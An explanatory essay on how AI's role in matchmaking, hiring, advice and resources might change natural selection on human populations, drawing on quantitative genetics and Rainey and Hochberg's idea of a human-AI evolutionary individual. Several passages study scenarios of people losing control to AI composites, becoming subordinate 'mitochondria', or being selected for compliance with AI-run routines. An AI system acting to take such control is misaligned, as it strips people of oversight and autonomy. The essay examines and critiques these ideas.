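# How AI mediation of decisions, communication and resources could change natural selection on human populations

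## What selection on a human population is, and what AI would have to do to change it

Natural selection is the process by which the inherited traits of those who leave more surviving offspring become more common in a population. It acts on people as it does on other organisms, and it has continued through farming, cities and modern medicine. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now suggest partners, screen job applicants, answer medical questions and advise on money, all of which can affect who survives and who has children. If this continues for centuries, the traits that help people leave descendants might change, and leaving descendants might even come to depend on how closely a person's life is tied to these systems.

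Some writers expect people and AI systems to fuse into a new unit on which selection acts, while others expect AI's genetic effects to be too small to notice beside its cultural ones. Much of the disagreement depends on a few quantities that biologists first worked out for crops and livestock.

### Variation, inheritance and surviving children

LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a textbook chapter on evolutionary genetics, gives three requirements for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary in a trait, their survival and reproduction must depend partly on that trait, and the variation must be heritable, so that offspring tend to resemble their parents. The first two are enough for selection to occur, but without the third, selection doesn't change the next generation. In the chapter's example, mountain wildflowers with wider flowers attracted more bumblebees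 and produced more seed, so the plants that contributed to the next generation had flowers 17% wider than average. How much wider the next generation's flowers would be depends entirely on how heritable flower width is.

Fitness here means the number of surviving offspring a person leaves, relative to the population average. It does not measure health, merit or wellbeing. In a population that averages two, a childless Olympic athlete has a fitness of zero, and a sickly parent with four surviving children has a fitness of two. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016) stress the importance of the comparison with the average in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*. If chatbots halved everyone's number of children, the population would shrink, but selection would not change because relative fitness would stay the same. A selection pressure is a feature of the environment that makes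 people with some traits leave more surviving children than people with other traits.

Biologists measure selection on a trait with the selection differential, S, which is the trait's mean among parents, weighted by their number of children, minus its mean in the whole population. Suppose four women have their first child at 22, 26, 30 and 34, and have 3, 2, 2 and 1 children respectively. Their average age at first birth is 28. Counting each woman once per child gives 26.5, so S is −1.5 years. S also equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, or how much the two rise and fall together. It is therefore zero if everyone has the same trait value or if the average number of children does not vary with the trait.

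### The breeder's equation

Heritability, written h², is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences that parents pass on. It runs from 0 to 1 and describes a population in a particular environment, so it can change when the environment does. Multiplying it by the selection differential gives the response R, the shift in the population's mean from one generation to the next:

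R = h²S

Plant breeders in Illinois have been selecting maize for oil content for more than a century. In 1897 their crop averaged 4.78% oil. They bred from 24 plants that averaged 5.2%, and the offspring averaged 5.1%. The parents were 0.42 percentage points above the crop average and the offspring were 0.32 points above it, so heritability (h²) was about 0.76.

For people the numbers are usually smaller. If a trait has h² = 0.3 and S = 0.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the mean), the mean moves by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations per generation. After ten generations, or about 280 years at 28 years each, it has moved 0.3 standard deviations. If the trait were men's height, with a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, the mean would rise by 2 millimetres per generation and 2 centimetres in all. An average man at the end would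 be taller than about 62% of men at the start.

An S of 0.1 is a fairly strong pressure. If half the population has a trait, in a country where women average 1.5 surviving children, S reaches 0.1 when one half averages 1.65 children and the other 1.35, a gap of 22%.

Multiplying by ten assumes that h² and S stay constant. In the Illinois maize they held steady well enough for breeders to raise mean oil content from 4.7% in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004, but the breeders selected in the same direction every year. Natural selection is less consistent. Over several decades of measurement on one Galápagos island, selection on the medium ground finch reversed direction a number of times.

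### Why births now matter more than deaths

Stulp and colleagues argue that selection acts on differences in reproduction, and that early death is only one cause of those differences. They are responding to the broadcaster David Attenborough, who said that people halted natural selection once they could rear 90–95% of their babies. The popular idea that modern medicine ended human evolution is likewise based only on deaths.

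The shift in selection from deaths to births came with the demographic transition, the change from high mortality and fertility to low levels of both. Mortality fell first, and fertility followed. The transition began in north-western Europe around 1800 and has since reached every part of the world (Corbett, Courtiol and colleagues, 2018, *The transition to modernity and chronic disease*).

An index devised by the geneticist James Crow separates the two sources of selection. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, write it as

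I = P_d/P_s + V_f/x²

where P_d is the proportion of people who die before reproductive age, P_s the proportion who survive to it, V_f the variance in the number of children per woman, and x the average number. If 40% die young, the first term is 0.67. If 2% do, it is 0.02. The second term need not fall nearly as far. Henneberg and Rühli give 0.42 for a rural district of Poland in 1963, where women averaged 3.6 children, and 0.10 for a group of small-town schoolteachers in 1978, who had unusually uniform families. Even the teachers' figure is five times the mortality term of a population that loses 2% of its young.

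Crow's index measures only the opportunity for selection, the most that selection could change a population if fitness were fully heritable. Henneberg and Rühli think selection now causes little of that change, because couples with effective contraception have one or two children whatever their biological capacity. In their view, the heritability of family size has therefore dropped from an already low 0.15 or so to nearly zero. Stulp and colleagues argue that the response to selection can instead become stronger, because a larger share of the remaining differences between people is genetic when health care and living conditions become more uniform.

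The two arguments partly concern different things. Henneberg and Rühli write about fecundity, the physical ability to have children, and they concede that the evidence on its decline is equivocal. Contraception weakens the link between fecundity and births, but births still depend on whether people want children, find a partner and start early enough. Selection can act on any heritable trait that affects these factors. An AI system that gives advice or arranges introductions would also influence births through them.

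Fitness depends on when people have children as well as how many they have. If two family lines each grow by half every generation, but one has generations of 25 years and the other of 30, then after 150 years the faster line is about 11 times its starting size and the slower one less than 8 times, though parents in both had equally large families. In a shrinking population, the slower line has the advantage. If both lines lose a fifth of their number each generation, the faster one is down to 26% of its starting size after 150 years and the slower one to 33%. For this reason Stulp and colleagues warn against using a simple count of children to measure fitness when a population is growing or shrinking, and many rich countries now have fertility below replacement.

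### Change within a lifetime, in culture and in genes

Discussions of technology and evolution often run together three processes that work at very different speeds.

Change within a lifetime involves no selection. A driver who follows spoken directions for ten years may lose some sense of direction, but the driver's children do not inherit the loss. When everyone's surroundings change, a whole population can change in this way, and the result can look like evolution. Such changes can even go in the opposite direction from selection. *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population* (Byars, Ewbank and colleagues, 2009) predicted from births among women in a Massachusetts health study that selection would make their descendants slightly shorter, even though better food and less childhood disease had been making Americans taller.

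Cultural selection occurs when a learned practice spreads because the people who hold it are copied more, or have more children who keep it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes this process as having the same parts as genetic selection: ideas vary, people pass them on by imitation and teaching, and the catchier or more useful ones spread further and last longer. A practice can spread by one route without the other. Monastic celibacy spread widely by copying, though monks had few children to teach. The Hutterites, a religious community that aims to have large families, are an example of spread through having more children. Hutterite women averaged about ten children in the nineteenth century, compared with about six in a Catholic village in Poland in the same period.

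Genetic selection changes how common particular gene variants are. Most human traits depend on a great many variants that each have a small effect, so a trait can change noticeably while the frequency of each variant barely changes. In a simulation in the LibreTexts chapter, the average individual carries 100 variants that increase a trait and the average selected parent carries 108, which corresponds to a rise in each variant's frequency from 50% to 54%.

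Telling genetic change from other kinds of change takes family records or DNA, and is difficult even with them. American red squirrels, for example, now give birth earlier in the year than they used to. *Climate change and mammals*, a review of such cases, compares the 0.6 days per generation that the breeder's equation predicts with an observed genetic shift of 0.8 days. The two figures are close, but the review notes that critics have challenged the statistical method behind the second.

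A single AI system could set off all three processes. Suppose a widely used assistant tends to advise people to finish their training before having children. A woman who takes the advice and has her first child at 33 has changed her own life. If her friends follow her example, the custom spreads. If people who ignore the advice have more children, and they ignore it partly because of heritable differences in temperament, genes that contribute to that temperament become slightly more common. The first two effects could appear within a few years, but the genetic change would take generations to measure.

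### AI mediation and integration

AI mediation means that an AI system acts as an intermediary in a decision, a conversation or access to a resource, and its output affects the outcome. Integration is how much a person relies on and is served by AI systems in daily decisions, communication and access to resources. Mediation can affect people with hardly any integration. For example, a job applicant who has never used a chatbot may still miss out on an interview because a model ranked the application low.

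The best-known figures on the scale of AI use are Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people in each country who use it. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the world share rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. By the second quarter it was 18.8%, with averages of 28.8% in the global North and 16.2% in the global South, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Growth this fast comes entirely from people taking up a new tool and copying one another, because a few months is too short for a new generation to be born and reach working age.

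These estimates measure AI mediation poorly. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), which republishes an earlier round of the Microsoft series, covers only selected AI websites and apps, according to its notes. It leaves out AI features built into other software, so it would not count the job applicant above. A count of users also doesn't measure how much each of them relies on the tool.

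### What a new selection pressure requires

Selection can act on integration with AI only if four conditions hold together. People must differ in integration, the difference must change how many surviving children they have, their children must inherit the difference, and the selection pressure must last for generations.

People differ widely in integration today, but differences in access may not last. Suppose integrated people have 10% more surviving children than others. S is about 0.05 standard deviations when half the population is integrated, but falls to about 0.01 when 99% is, because people then vary little in integration. A technology that everyone uses in the same way can still alter selection on another trait. If every couple met through the same matching system, and the system gave tall people more introductions, there would be selection on height but not on integration. The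 remaining conditions would then apply to height.

AI can benefit people without changing how many surviving children they have. A medical assistant that added ten years to the lives of 70-year-olds would do great good but barely affect fitness, since nearly all of its users would have finished having children. A correlation between AI use and family size would not be enough to show that AI affects family size, because heavy users may also be more urban or more educated, and both can affect family size independently of AI.

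Decisions made outside a population can weaken an existing selection pressure as well as create a new one. In a herd of wild red deer, females that gave birth earlier in the year left more offspring. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* reports a selection differential (S) of −1.37 days and a heritability of 0.17, which together predict that births will move about a quarter of a day earlier per generation. The predicted shift over the 45 years of the study was two days among females that died naturally and indistinguishable from zero among those that people culled.

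Genetic inheritance of integration would be hard to show, because children also get their parents' money, language and habits. No one has a gene for using a chatbot, but curiosity, caution or trust in strangers might be partly heritable and might affect how readily a person starts using one. If wealthy households both had more children and bought them better AI tutors, integration would rise from one generation to the next without genetic change. When children pick up integration from their parents through upbringing alone, the outcome is cultural selection. *An exact form of the breeder's equation*, a theoretical paper, divides the total change in a trait into five components, of which the familiar h²S is only one. Another is a "spurious" response, which arises from a covariance between parents' fitness and their offspring's trait.

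Ancient DNA gives some idea of how long genetic change can take and how it can be reversed. *Humans Haven't Stopped Evolving* (Brouillette, 2026) describes a study of some 16,000 ancient and modern genomes, in which a gene variant linked to tuberculosis risk appeared about 9,000 years ago, took 6,000 years to reach 9% of the population in Europe, and then declined to 3% today. Alexandre Courtiol, an evolutionary biologist and one of Corbett's co-authors, doubts that selection can adapt people to modern life, because the environment changes too fast (*The dark side of our genes*, Medical Xpress, 2018). Ten generations before 2026 was the 1740s. Developers now replace their AI models within months, so a pressure that lasted ten generations would have to come from something that stayed the same through hundreds of replacements, such as a steady tendency of AI advice to delay childbearing.

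## The view that success will depend on integration with AI

A selection pressure can outlast hundreds of AI models only if something durable sustains it. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier think people's dependence on AI could be durable enough. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they argue that humans and AI could come to function as one "integrated evolutionary individual".

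They make two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that people who are more integrated with AI will leave more descendants, while people remain the only things that reproduce. The second is that a person and an AI system will reproduce together, so that selection acts on the pair. Most of the biology they draw on concerns the second claim.

### How separate organisms become one

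A transition in individuality is an evolutionary change in which separate entities come to reproduce and face selection as one unit. For example, genes that once copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes. Single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some solitary insects gave rise to colonies with a queen and workers.

Rainey and Hochberg's main example is the eukaryotic cell, which makes up every animal, plant and fungus. It began as a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that had previously reproduced independently. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have lost most of their genes. Neither partner can now reproduce without the other, so a mitochondrion that badly damages its cell usually damages its own chances of reproducing too.

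Biologists call a transition fraternal when the members of the new unit are relatives, like the cells of one animal, and egalitarian when they are unrelated, like the two microbes. In a fraternal transition, the members already resemble each other, so the difficulty is to explain how the group begins to reproduce as a whole. In an egalitarian transition, each partner can already reproduce, so the difficulty is to explain how a successful pair leaves offspring that form the same kind of pair. This second difficulty would apply to a union of people and AI.

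Any explanation also has to avoid circular reasoning, because natural selection could build a way for groups to reproduce only if groups already vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, avoids this problem with scaffolds, outside structures that give groups or partnerships these properties before they can produce them by themselves.

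Rainey's natural example is a pond with reeds. Bacteria need the oxygen at the surface but cannot float, so a cell settles on a reed and grows into a mat around it. The mat eventually becomes too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat drifts over and colonises the empty reed. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, the sinking makes room for new ones, and the single founding cell makes each new mat resemble its parent. Under these conditions, fast-growing cells are at a disadvantage if their mats sink early. Slower cells that make more of the glue holding the mat together can outcompete them over the long run, although no cell has an inborn ability to form a body.

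### The red and green bacteria

Rainey reports a laboratory experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell built a scaffold for unrelated partners. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether their fluorescent protein was red or green. They put equal numbers of each into 60 wells of a plastic plate. An even mixture glows yellow, and they selected for yellowness.

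Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from an equal mix. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each of the other 30 and used them to found 60 new communities in a fresh plate. In a control, they chose the 30 parents at random.

After 35 cycles, green cells had taken over every control community because they grow faster, but the communities bred for colour were still yellow. Selection among communities had overcome the advantage that green cells had within each one. It had also overcome chance, since even a perfectly balanced community would often yield a sample with 45 or 55 red cells in 100 instead of 50.

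The red and green cells had not evolved a way to keep the mixture even. Offspring communities resembled their parents only because the experimenters moved cells from one well to the next. Rainey expects that with more time, mutations would make the two kinds of cell interact. If one community in ten normally resembled its parent, and a mutant red cell that responded to green cells raised that to one in two, the mutant's communities would soon replace the rest. A mathematical model that Rainey published with Doulcier and others in 2020 supports this expectation. In the model, the cells evolved a way to correct the mixture, and it kept working after the modellers removed the scaffold.

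The experiment shows that a scaffold can work, but under much harsher selection than people are likely to face. Half of the communities left two offspring and half left none, depending only on their colour. This makes the fertility term in Crow's index 1, compared with 0.42 in the Polish district and 0.10 among the schoolteachers, and only part of the variation in human family size could be related to AI. The experiment's 35 cycles took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take about 980 years.

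### AI that persists without reproducing

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adapts this theory to a partner that people made themselves. "Autogenic" means that the new component comes from inside the lineage, whereas the archaeon and the bacterium came from separate lineages. Tools and language also came from inside the human lineage, but they changed human evolution without creating a new kind of individual. Some cancers, by contrast, have become lineages of their own, such as a tumour that passes from dog to dog.

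Rainey describes three ways AI might become more than a tool. AI systems might persist and change which people succeed, without reproducing. They might reproduce as lineages of their own and form partnerships with people. Or parents might pass AI to their children as part of normal development.

In Rainey's view, today's large language models broadly fit the route without reproduction. Developers collect information from users, retrain the model and keep the changes that improve it. The system accumulates improvements as a lineage of organisms does, but it has no offspring that compete with one another. Rainey compares the process to Lamarckian inheritance, the old idea that a blacksmith's children inherit the strong arms their parent developed at work.

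A persistent AI system of this kind can affect human evolution by mediating people's access to what they need. Rainey's earlier draft of *Autogenic transitions in individuality* lists communication, decision-making and the allocation of resources as areas of mediation. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of Rainey and Hochberg's article, names partner choice, careers and education as areas that AI already influences. It also describes a feedback loop in which people train AI and AI changes how people behave. As people come to rely on AI for memory and coordination, they find it harder to manage without it.

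Suppose an AI assistant helps its users find homes, partners and childcare, and is much more effective for those who give it access to their messages and bank accounts. If these users settle down two years earlier than people who share less, and have larger families as a result, and if willingness to share is partly heritable, selection will favour people who share more. The assistant does not need to reproduce for this to happen, because it is part of the users' environment, although it also responds to them.

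This is ordinary natural selection and can be explained without a theory of transitions. The claim still requires evidence that integration affects births or survival, which Rainey's papers do not provide. The draft says that people's evolutionary success "may become increasingly coupled" to integration with AI. The published version changes "may become" to "becomes" but gives no data on births to support the firmer wording.

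Rainey calls AI a scaffold on this route. In the experiment, AI would correspond to the plastic plate and the people running it, not to the red or green cells. But the plate kept the communities apart, and the experimenters chose which ones to copy and copied them. An assistant open to everyone doesn't divide people into groups or copy the groups that do well. It can influence which people have children, but that is only part of what the scaffold did in the laboratory.

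The scaffold is stronger in what Rainey calls a boundary case, where institutions ensure that people reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems. For example, two religious communities of equal size might each allow marriage only through their own AI matchmaker. If women in the first average 2.4 surviving children and women in the second 1.8, and all the children stay and marry by the same rules, the first community will make up 81% of the total after five generations. Its matchmaker will have gained a larger share of users because its users had more children. Rainey writes in the draft that a human–AI composite could acquire "a rudimentary heredity" in such a case, since children would inherit the tie to a particular system.

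Rainey still holds that this produces no new individual, because the first matchmaker has gained users but has no offspring. To evolve as a unit, composites would have to exist in numbers, differ from one another and produce new composites that resembled them. The draft takes from the biologist W. Ford Doolittle a distinction between endurance and reproduction. Systems that last longer have more influence on the future, but endurance only sorts through the systems that already exist. Reproduction keeps supplying new variants, so one improvement can build on another. With two matchmakers, selection can act only on the difference between them. It could act on many more differences if two million families each had their own matchmaker and passed a copy to their children.

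In a blog post with the same title as Rainey and Hochberg's article, Bownds (2025) takes their main suggestion to be that competition between cultures could become competition between hybrids of culture and AI. The two communities would fit that reading. But it treats whole societies as the competitors, and societies are poor candidates for evolutionary individuals, as Rainey argues in a 2023 paper.

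### AI that parents pass on and firms that copy themselves

On the second route, AI systems would copy themselves, vary and compete, and some lineages would form lasting partnerships with people. This route would most closely resemble the partnership between the two ancient microbes. It would also bring conflict, because an AI lineage could benefit from things that harm its human partners, and the partnership would need some way to punish or exclude cheats. Rainey notes that people design AI, so it is unclear what would count as reproduction.

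In the third route, parents or institutions copy the AI, so it doesn't need to copy itself. In the 2023 paper, Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. The child would receive a system that had adapted to the parents over years of use. Families would differ in their combinations of people and AI, those combinations would affect how many children they had, and the children would inherit them. Selection would act on these human-AI composites from the first generation, before people had become dependent on their devices.

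Parents already do a little of this when they hand down a phone with its apps or add the family's subscriptions to a new one. Rainey called such a transition "imminently realizable" in 2023. The draft of the later paper calls the example "naive" but keeps the principle that reliable transmission from parent to child is enough.

The law would have to settle which parent's system the child receives. Rainey thinks copying from one parent would work best, since mitochondria come only from the mother and conflict between two parents' mitochondria would probably harm the child. But if children received only their mother's system, a son's copy would end with him, so its effect on his chances of fatherhood would not influence whether the system spread. A version that made daughters slightly more likely to have children could therefore spread even if it made sons much less likely to.

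Rainey is more worried that a government or religious group controlling the copying could alter what passed to children and bias a whole generation's behaviour towards its own goals.

People have passed down tools for as long as they have made them, yet nobody thinks of a carpenter and a hammer as a new organism. Rainey accepts this objection's parallel between AI and older tools, and even allows that scaffolds could in principle act on people and hammers. But AI, unlike a hammer, learns from its user and responds immediately, so the two can adapt to each other quickly. Most of that adaptation, however, would happen within a lifetime and involve no selection.

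Rainey's 2026 paper adds an example that might not require a law. Businesses vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce, because training new staff and rebuilding an organisation is expensive. If a portable AI system held a firm's routines and knowledge, it could be copied to a new place and recruit people there. The new firm would resemble its parent, and market competition would favour firms that were good at producing others like themselves.

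Rainey credits the idea to Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* is a short theoretical paper with preliminary results. In it, he argues that AI agents could soon make it easy and profitable for businesses to replicate. People and agents would become more dependent on each other as the firms specialised, and both could lose autonomy. Political and religious organisations might change in the same way.

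This example is less relevant to human descent than the inherited device. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep workers according to how well they comply with AI-run routines. The firms would do this by hiring and dismissal. An employee dismissed for ignoring the system might still have four children, while the most compliant employee has none. Routines could spread from firm to firm in this way for decades without any genetic effect.

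### People as the mitochondria

According to Rainey, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which has a vital but subordinate role. People might likewise end up supplying energy and reproduction to a human-AI composite while AI handled the information.

The 2026 paper presents this as a warning. Parts have lost autonomy in every known transition, and nothing in evolutionary theory ensures that the lineage that started the process will end up in control. Having invented AI would not protect people, because selection on composites depends on how well they reproduce, not on where their parts came from. Hochberg is calmer in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, calling such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". Hochberg notes that many earlier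 losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life.

The warning depends on composites reproducing as units, so it does not apply to AI that merely persists. People could still lose control to such a system by giving it decisions they can no longer check or take back. That would be a political failure, and it could happen within one generation without any change in who has children.

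### Differences, two parents and constant replacement

A single AI system that served everyone equally well would create no selection on integration, however much people depended on it, just as piped water doesn't lead some city dwellers to have more children than others. Rainey's best reply is that people can share a system but be coupled to it in different ways, and selection could act on those differences. For example, one person might follow its medical advice while another ignores it, or one might have an assistant with 20 years of memories while another's starts afresh every morning. If such differences disappeared, selection might still act as it does on mitochondria. Practically everyone has working mitochondria, so selection no longer favours having them, but it still removes serious defects in them. Similarly, in a society that could no longer function without AI, selection might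 act against the few people who could not use it.

Sexual reproduction can quickly separate the inherited device from the genes that work well with it, a difficulty the bacteria did not face because they reproduce by dividing. If a woman has one copy of a rare gene variant that works unusually well with her family's AI, all of her children receive the AI, but each has only an even chance of inheriting the variant. After five generations down the female line, the chance that a descendant has both is 1 in 32.

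This separation slows the evolution of a partnership between people and AI but does not rule it out. Mitochondria and nuclear genes also separate whenever people have children, yet they still work together. A nuclear gene variant that works well with most of the mitochondria in a population can spread through all of it. Variants that suited most families' AI could spread in the same way if the AI stayed similar for long enough.

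A family's AI system may not stay distinctive long enough for a child to inherit its differences from other families' systems, because developers keep replacing it. Suppose the developer releases an update every three months. If each update removes 1% of the remaining difference, about a third is left after 28 years. If each removes 5%, only 0.3% is left, and the child would inherit the developer's latest product with few traces of the parents.

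Rainey could answer that the hardware and even the model matter less than the family's records, which can move intact from one model to the next. Cells also constantly replace their proteins without losing what they inherit. This is a good answer if the family's records are stable and shape what the AI does. It is weaker if most of the AI's behaviour comes from the shared model, as it would for a family that asked the same chatbot the same questions as everyone else.

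Rainey wrote in 2023 that people and their gut microbes would evolve as one unit if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and none arrived later. Current AI doesn't meet that standard, because people get new versions several times a year from the same few suppliers rather than inheriting it from their parents. A law could change that, but it would have to restrict updates and switching as well as require parents' AI to be copied to their children, and parents would have to accept an outdated assistant for their child.

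### Scepticism about human transitions

In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023), the biologist Daniel McShea doubts that human societies have become individuals in the way that ant colonies have. The paper, published in the same journal issue as Rainey's, does not discuss AI, but its tests can be applied to human–AI composites.

McShea first argues that selection can act on a group only if its members interact much more with one another than with outsiders. People's families, workplaces, clubs and nations all overlap, so the boundaries between these groups are unclear. A person and one private AI assistant would form a fairly distinct pair, but a person who uses several AI systems, each shared with millions of others, would not form such a distinct group with them.

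McShea also argues that societies mostly persist or grow, and seldom reproduce. An aspen can spread across a hillside, and a dormant microbe can outlive its competitors, but only reproduction allows many variants to be tested at once, so only reproduction is likely to produce complex adaptations. Rainey draws the same conclusion about AI that persists without reproducing. Retraining lets such systems improve far faster than an aspen, but it improves whatever the developers measure, and they have no obvious reason to measure how many children their users have.

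The other two tests are specialisation and the loss of parts, both of which can result from selection. Members of highly integrated colonies specialise for life, often with bodies suited to their roles, whereas a firefighter can become a pianist. Parts of a larger individual also tend to lose some of their own parts. Mitochondria lost genes, and some worker insects have no ovaries. McShea knows of no comparable loss in people, who can still survive alone in the wild. Human brains seem to have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but McShea does not consider this conclusive, and the apparent shrinkage began long before AI. If people were turning into something like mitochondria, such losses would be one sign, but they would come late in the process.

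Rainey can accept much of this. Rainey's 2023 paper cites McShea in calling a human version of the beehive improbable, and it considers integration with AI partly because a person, unlike a society, already reproduces. McShea takes no firm position on whether societies have become individuals by some other path, leaves aside transitions that are still under way, and describes the evidence as mainly impressionistic. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), who edited the journal issue, write in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that they put McShea's paper last to emphasise that the whole field was "still largely speculative".

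Nejad Kourki (2025) argues in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* that a transition in individuality requires units that reproduce autonomously at the higher level, and that relaxing this requirement would leave the theory unable to explain much. This is a problem for the self-copying firms. A company that opens a hundred branches under one management has grown rather than reproduced, as a tree grows by adding cells. The branches would count as offspring only if they ran themselves, came to differ and founded branches of their own.

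Nejad Kourki also draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who points out that people learn from many members of their community, not just their parents. A habit learned from a dozen people cannot be clearly traced to any one of them, so it forms no line of descent on which selection could act. Children may well learn to use AI as much from friends and teachers as from their parents. Rainey's imagined law avoids this problem, at least for the contents of the device, by making parents the source.

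These objections count against the claim that composites of people and AI are new individuals. They are much weaker against the simpler claim that people who integrate with AI will have more children, because selection on people does not require AI to reproduce, have clear boundaries or belong to one family.

In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026), Edward Shi of Tianjin University of Finance and Economics Pearl River College asks what it would take for a person and an AI to share a mind. Shi offers the account as a supplement to Rainey and Hochberg's theory and describes five levels of integration. At the first, the AI is a tool that its user could drop without changing any mental habits. At the second, it organises information while the person sets the goals. At the third, the person and the AI develop stable routines in which each responds to the other. At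 the fourth, they have a shared history of records and corrections that affects what both do next.

At the fifth level, a person and an AI would jointly maintain memories of events and use them across many kinds of thinking. The person's recollection would change the AI's record, and what the AI retrieved would measurably change how the person later remembered the event. Shi considers this level "not established". Heavy use is not enough to reach it. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, for example, but the system remains an outside aid.

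Rainey and Hochberg's argument does not need the fifth level because, as Shi accepts, an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one. A mitochondrion, for example, shares no memories with the nucleus. The levels describe integration in more detail than a count of users does, but they rank people by how they think with AI, while fitness depends on how many children they have. A programmer who has worked with the same AI agents for ten years might reach the fourth level and still have fewer children than someone who only asks a chatbot for recipes.

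## The view that genetic effects will be real but small

AI could alter natural selection on people even if humans and AI never merged into a new kind of individual. Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, argues for this more modest view in "How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?", a 2024 article in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*. He considers everyday use of AI and calls its evolutionary consequences "inevitable but incremental". In the abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*, Brooks says that most attempts at the question have focused on dramatic possibilities such as AI annihilating or enslaving humanity.

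It is fairly safe to call these genetic effects inevitable. If AI has any effect on who has children, and the people it affects differ even slightly in their genes from everyone else, some gene variants will become a little more common. Predicting which traits will change is much riskier, and Brooks admits to "considerable speculation" there.

### AI as another species in the environment

In *Smaller brains?*, an essay for general readers, Brooks (2024) compares the spread of AI into many uses with the spread of microbes, plants and animals through a landscape. Species influence one another's evolution by competing with, hunting, infecting or helping each other. AI could influence human evolution in similar ways, even though it is not alive.

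Brooks's main example is the domestication of dogs. Brooks compares people living with AI to the wolves that lived near people. When Asian grey wolves began to do so about 30,000 years ago, people chased away or killed the more reactive ones. Genes for skittishness and aggression became rarer among the wolves that stayed, although nobody was deliberately breeding dogs.

In criminal justice, for example, which is one of the areas Brooks reviews, software that helps courts decide who goes to prison and for how long could select against impulsiveness and aggression, even if its makers only want to reduce crime. It would do so if it kept men with those traits in prison for more of the years when they might have become fathers. This selection would be much weaker than the selection on the wolves, because wolves that were killed could have no more pups, while most prisoners are eventually released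 and people whom an algorithm rejects for a job or a date can try elsewhere.

Brooks also compares AI to a mutualist, a species that exchanges benefits with another. Computers carry a "computational burden" for their users, as horses once carried loads. Brooks thinks that writing and shared knowledge had already reduced what each person needed to remember, and that human brains shrank as a result. If AI and searchable records take over more of this work, brains might shrink further and store less. Brooks sees a benefit, because babies with smaller heads are safer to deliver. People could still do remarkable things if they had access to the AI.

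A mutualist can evolve into a parasite, which lives at its host's expense, and Brooks suggests that social media has done this. It began as a useful way to keep in touch, then took so much attention that many users lack time for sleep and other people. If AI becomes better at holding attention by provoking anger and encouraging users to compare themselves with others, it could affect who survives and who has children. The least bleak outcome Brooks imagines is that people evolve a stronger resistance to social media and rage-bait.

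This comparison is imperfect because a parasite that passes only from parent to child does badly if its hosts have few children, whereas a social media platform loses little because it can recruit other people's children. Developers can also adjust a platform in days, while human generations take decades. Genes that helped people ignore one kind of rage-bait might be useless against the next, so any lasting resistance would probably have to come from a more general trait, such as self-control.

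### Attention, mood and sociability

Brooks also predicts selection on attention spans, personality types and susceptibility to mood disorders. Media that capture attention could contribute to selection on all three. People who find it hard to look away might miss many chances to meet a partner, and people prone to depression might suffer more from constant comparison with others. If both groups had fewer children as a result, selection would favour steadier attention and a lower risk of depression.

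Other products could have the opposite effect. A chatbot that helped people through depression might also help them keep their relationships and have children, which would weaken selection against susceptibility to depression. The direction of selection would therefore depend on which products people used, and could change as those products changed.

Brooks uses the term "artificial intimacy" for technology that imitates friendship and romantic relationships. Users treat a virtual friend as if it had feelings, because people have no evolved way of dealing with computers and so apply their ordinary social habits. Brooks suggests that human descendants might become warier of anyone they met through a screen, or might feel less lonely without human company and become more solitary.

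Natural selection explains greater wariness more easily than greater solitude. If some people are content with an AI partner and have no children, the next generation will come disproportionately from people who still wanted a human partner. Selection would favour solitude only if solitary people left more surviving children than sociable people. That might happen if AI gave parents the advice and help with childcare that they once needed from friends and relatives. Otherwise, changed habits would be a more likely cause of a more solitary population, even while selection favoured sociability. Brooks thinks AI friends and lovers are probably already affecting who finds a mate, but that would not by itself show a genetic effect.

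### Did human brains shrink as people shared knowledge?

The prediction of smaller brains is the easiest to check, because it extends a trend that Brooks believes is already under way. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, tried to date that trend. They compiled 985 measurements of skull capacity from fossil apes, human ancestors and modern people, covering the past 10 million years. They used change-point analysis, which fits a line that can bend to the data and estimates the dates of the bends.

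The trend line for brain volume began to climb steeply 2.1 million years ago, climbed less steeply from 1.5 million years ago, and turned downwards about 3,000 years ago (95% confidence interval 5,000 to 1,000 years ago). The decline was about 50 times as fast as the steepest earlier rise. At that rate, brains would lose 11% of their volume in 3,000 years.

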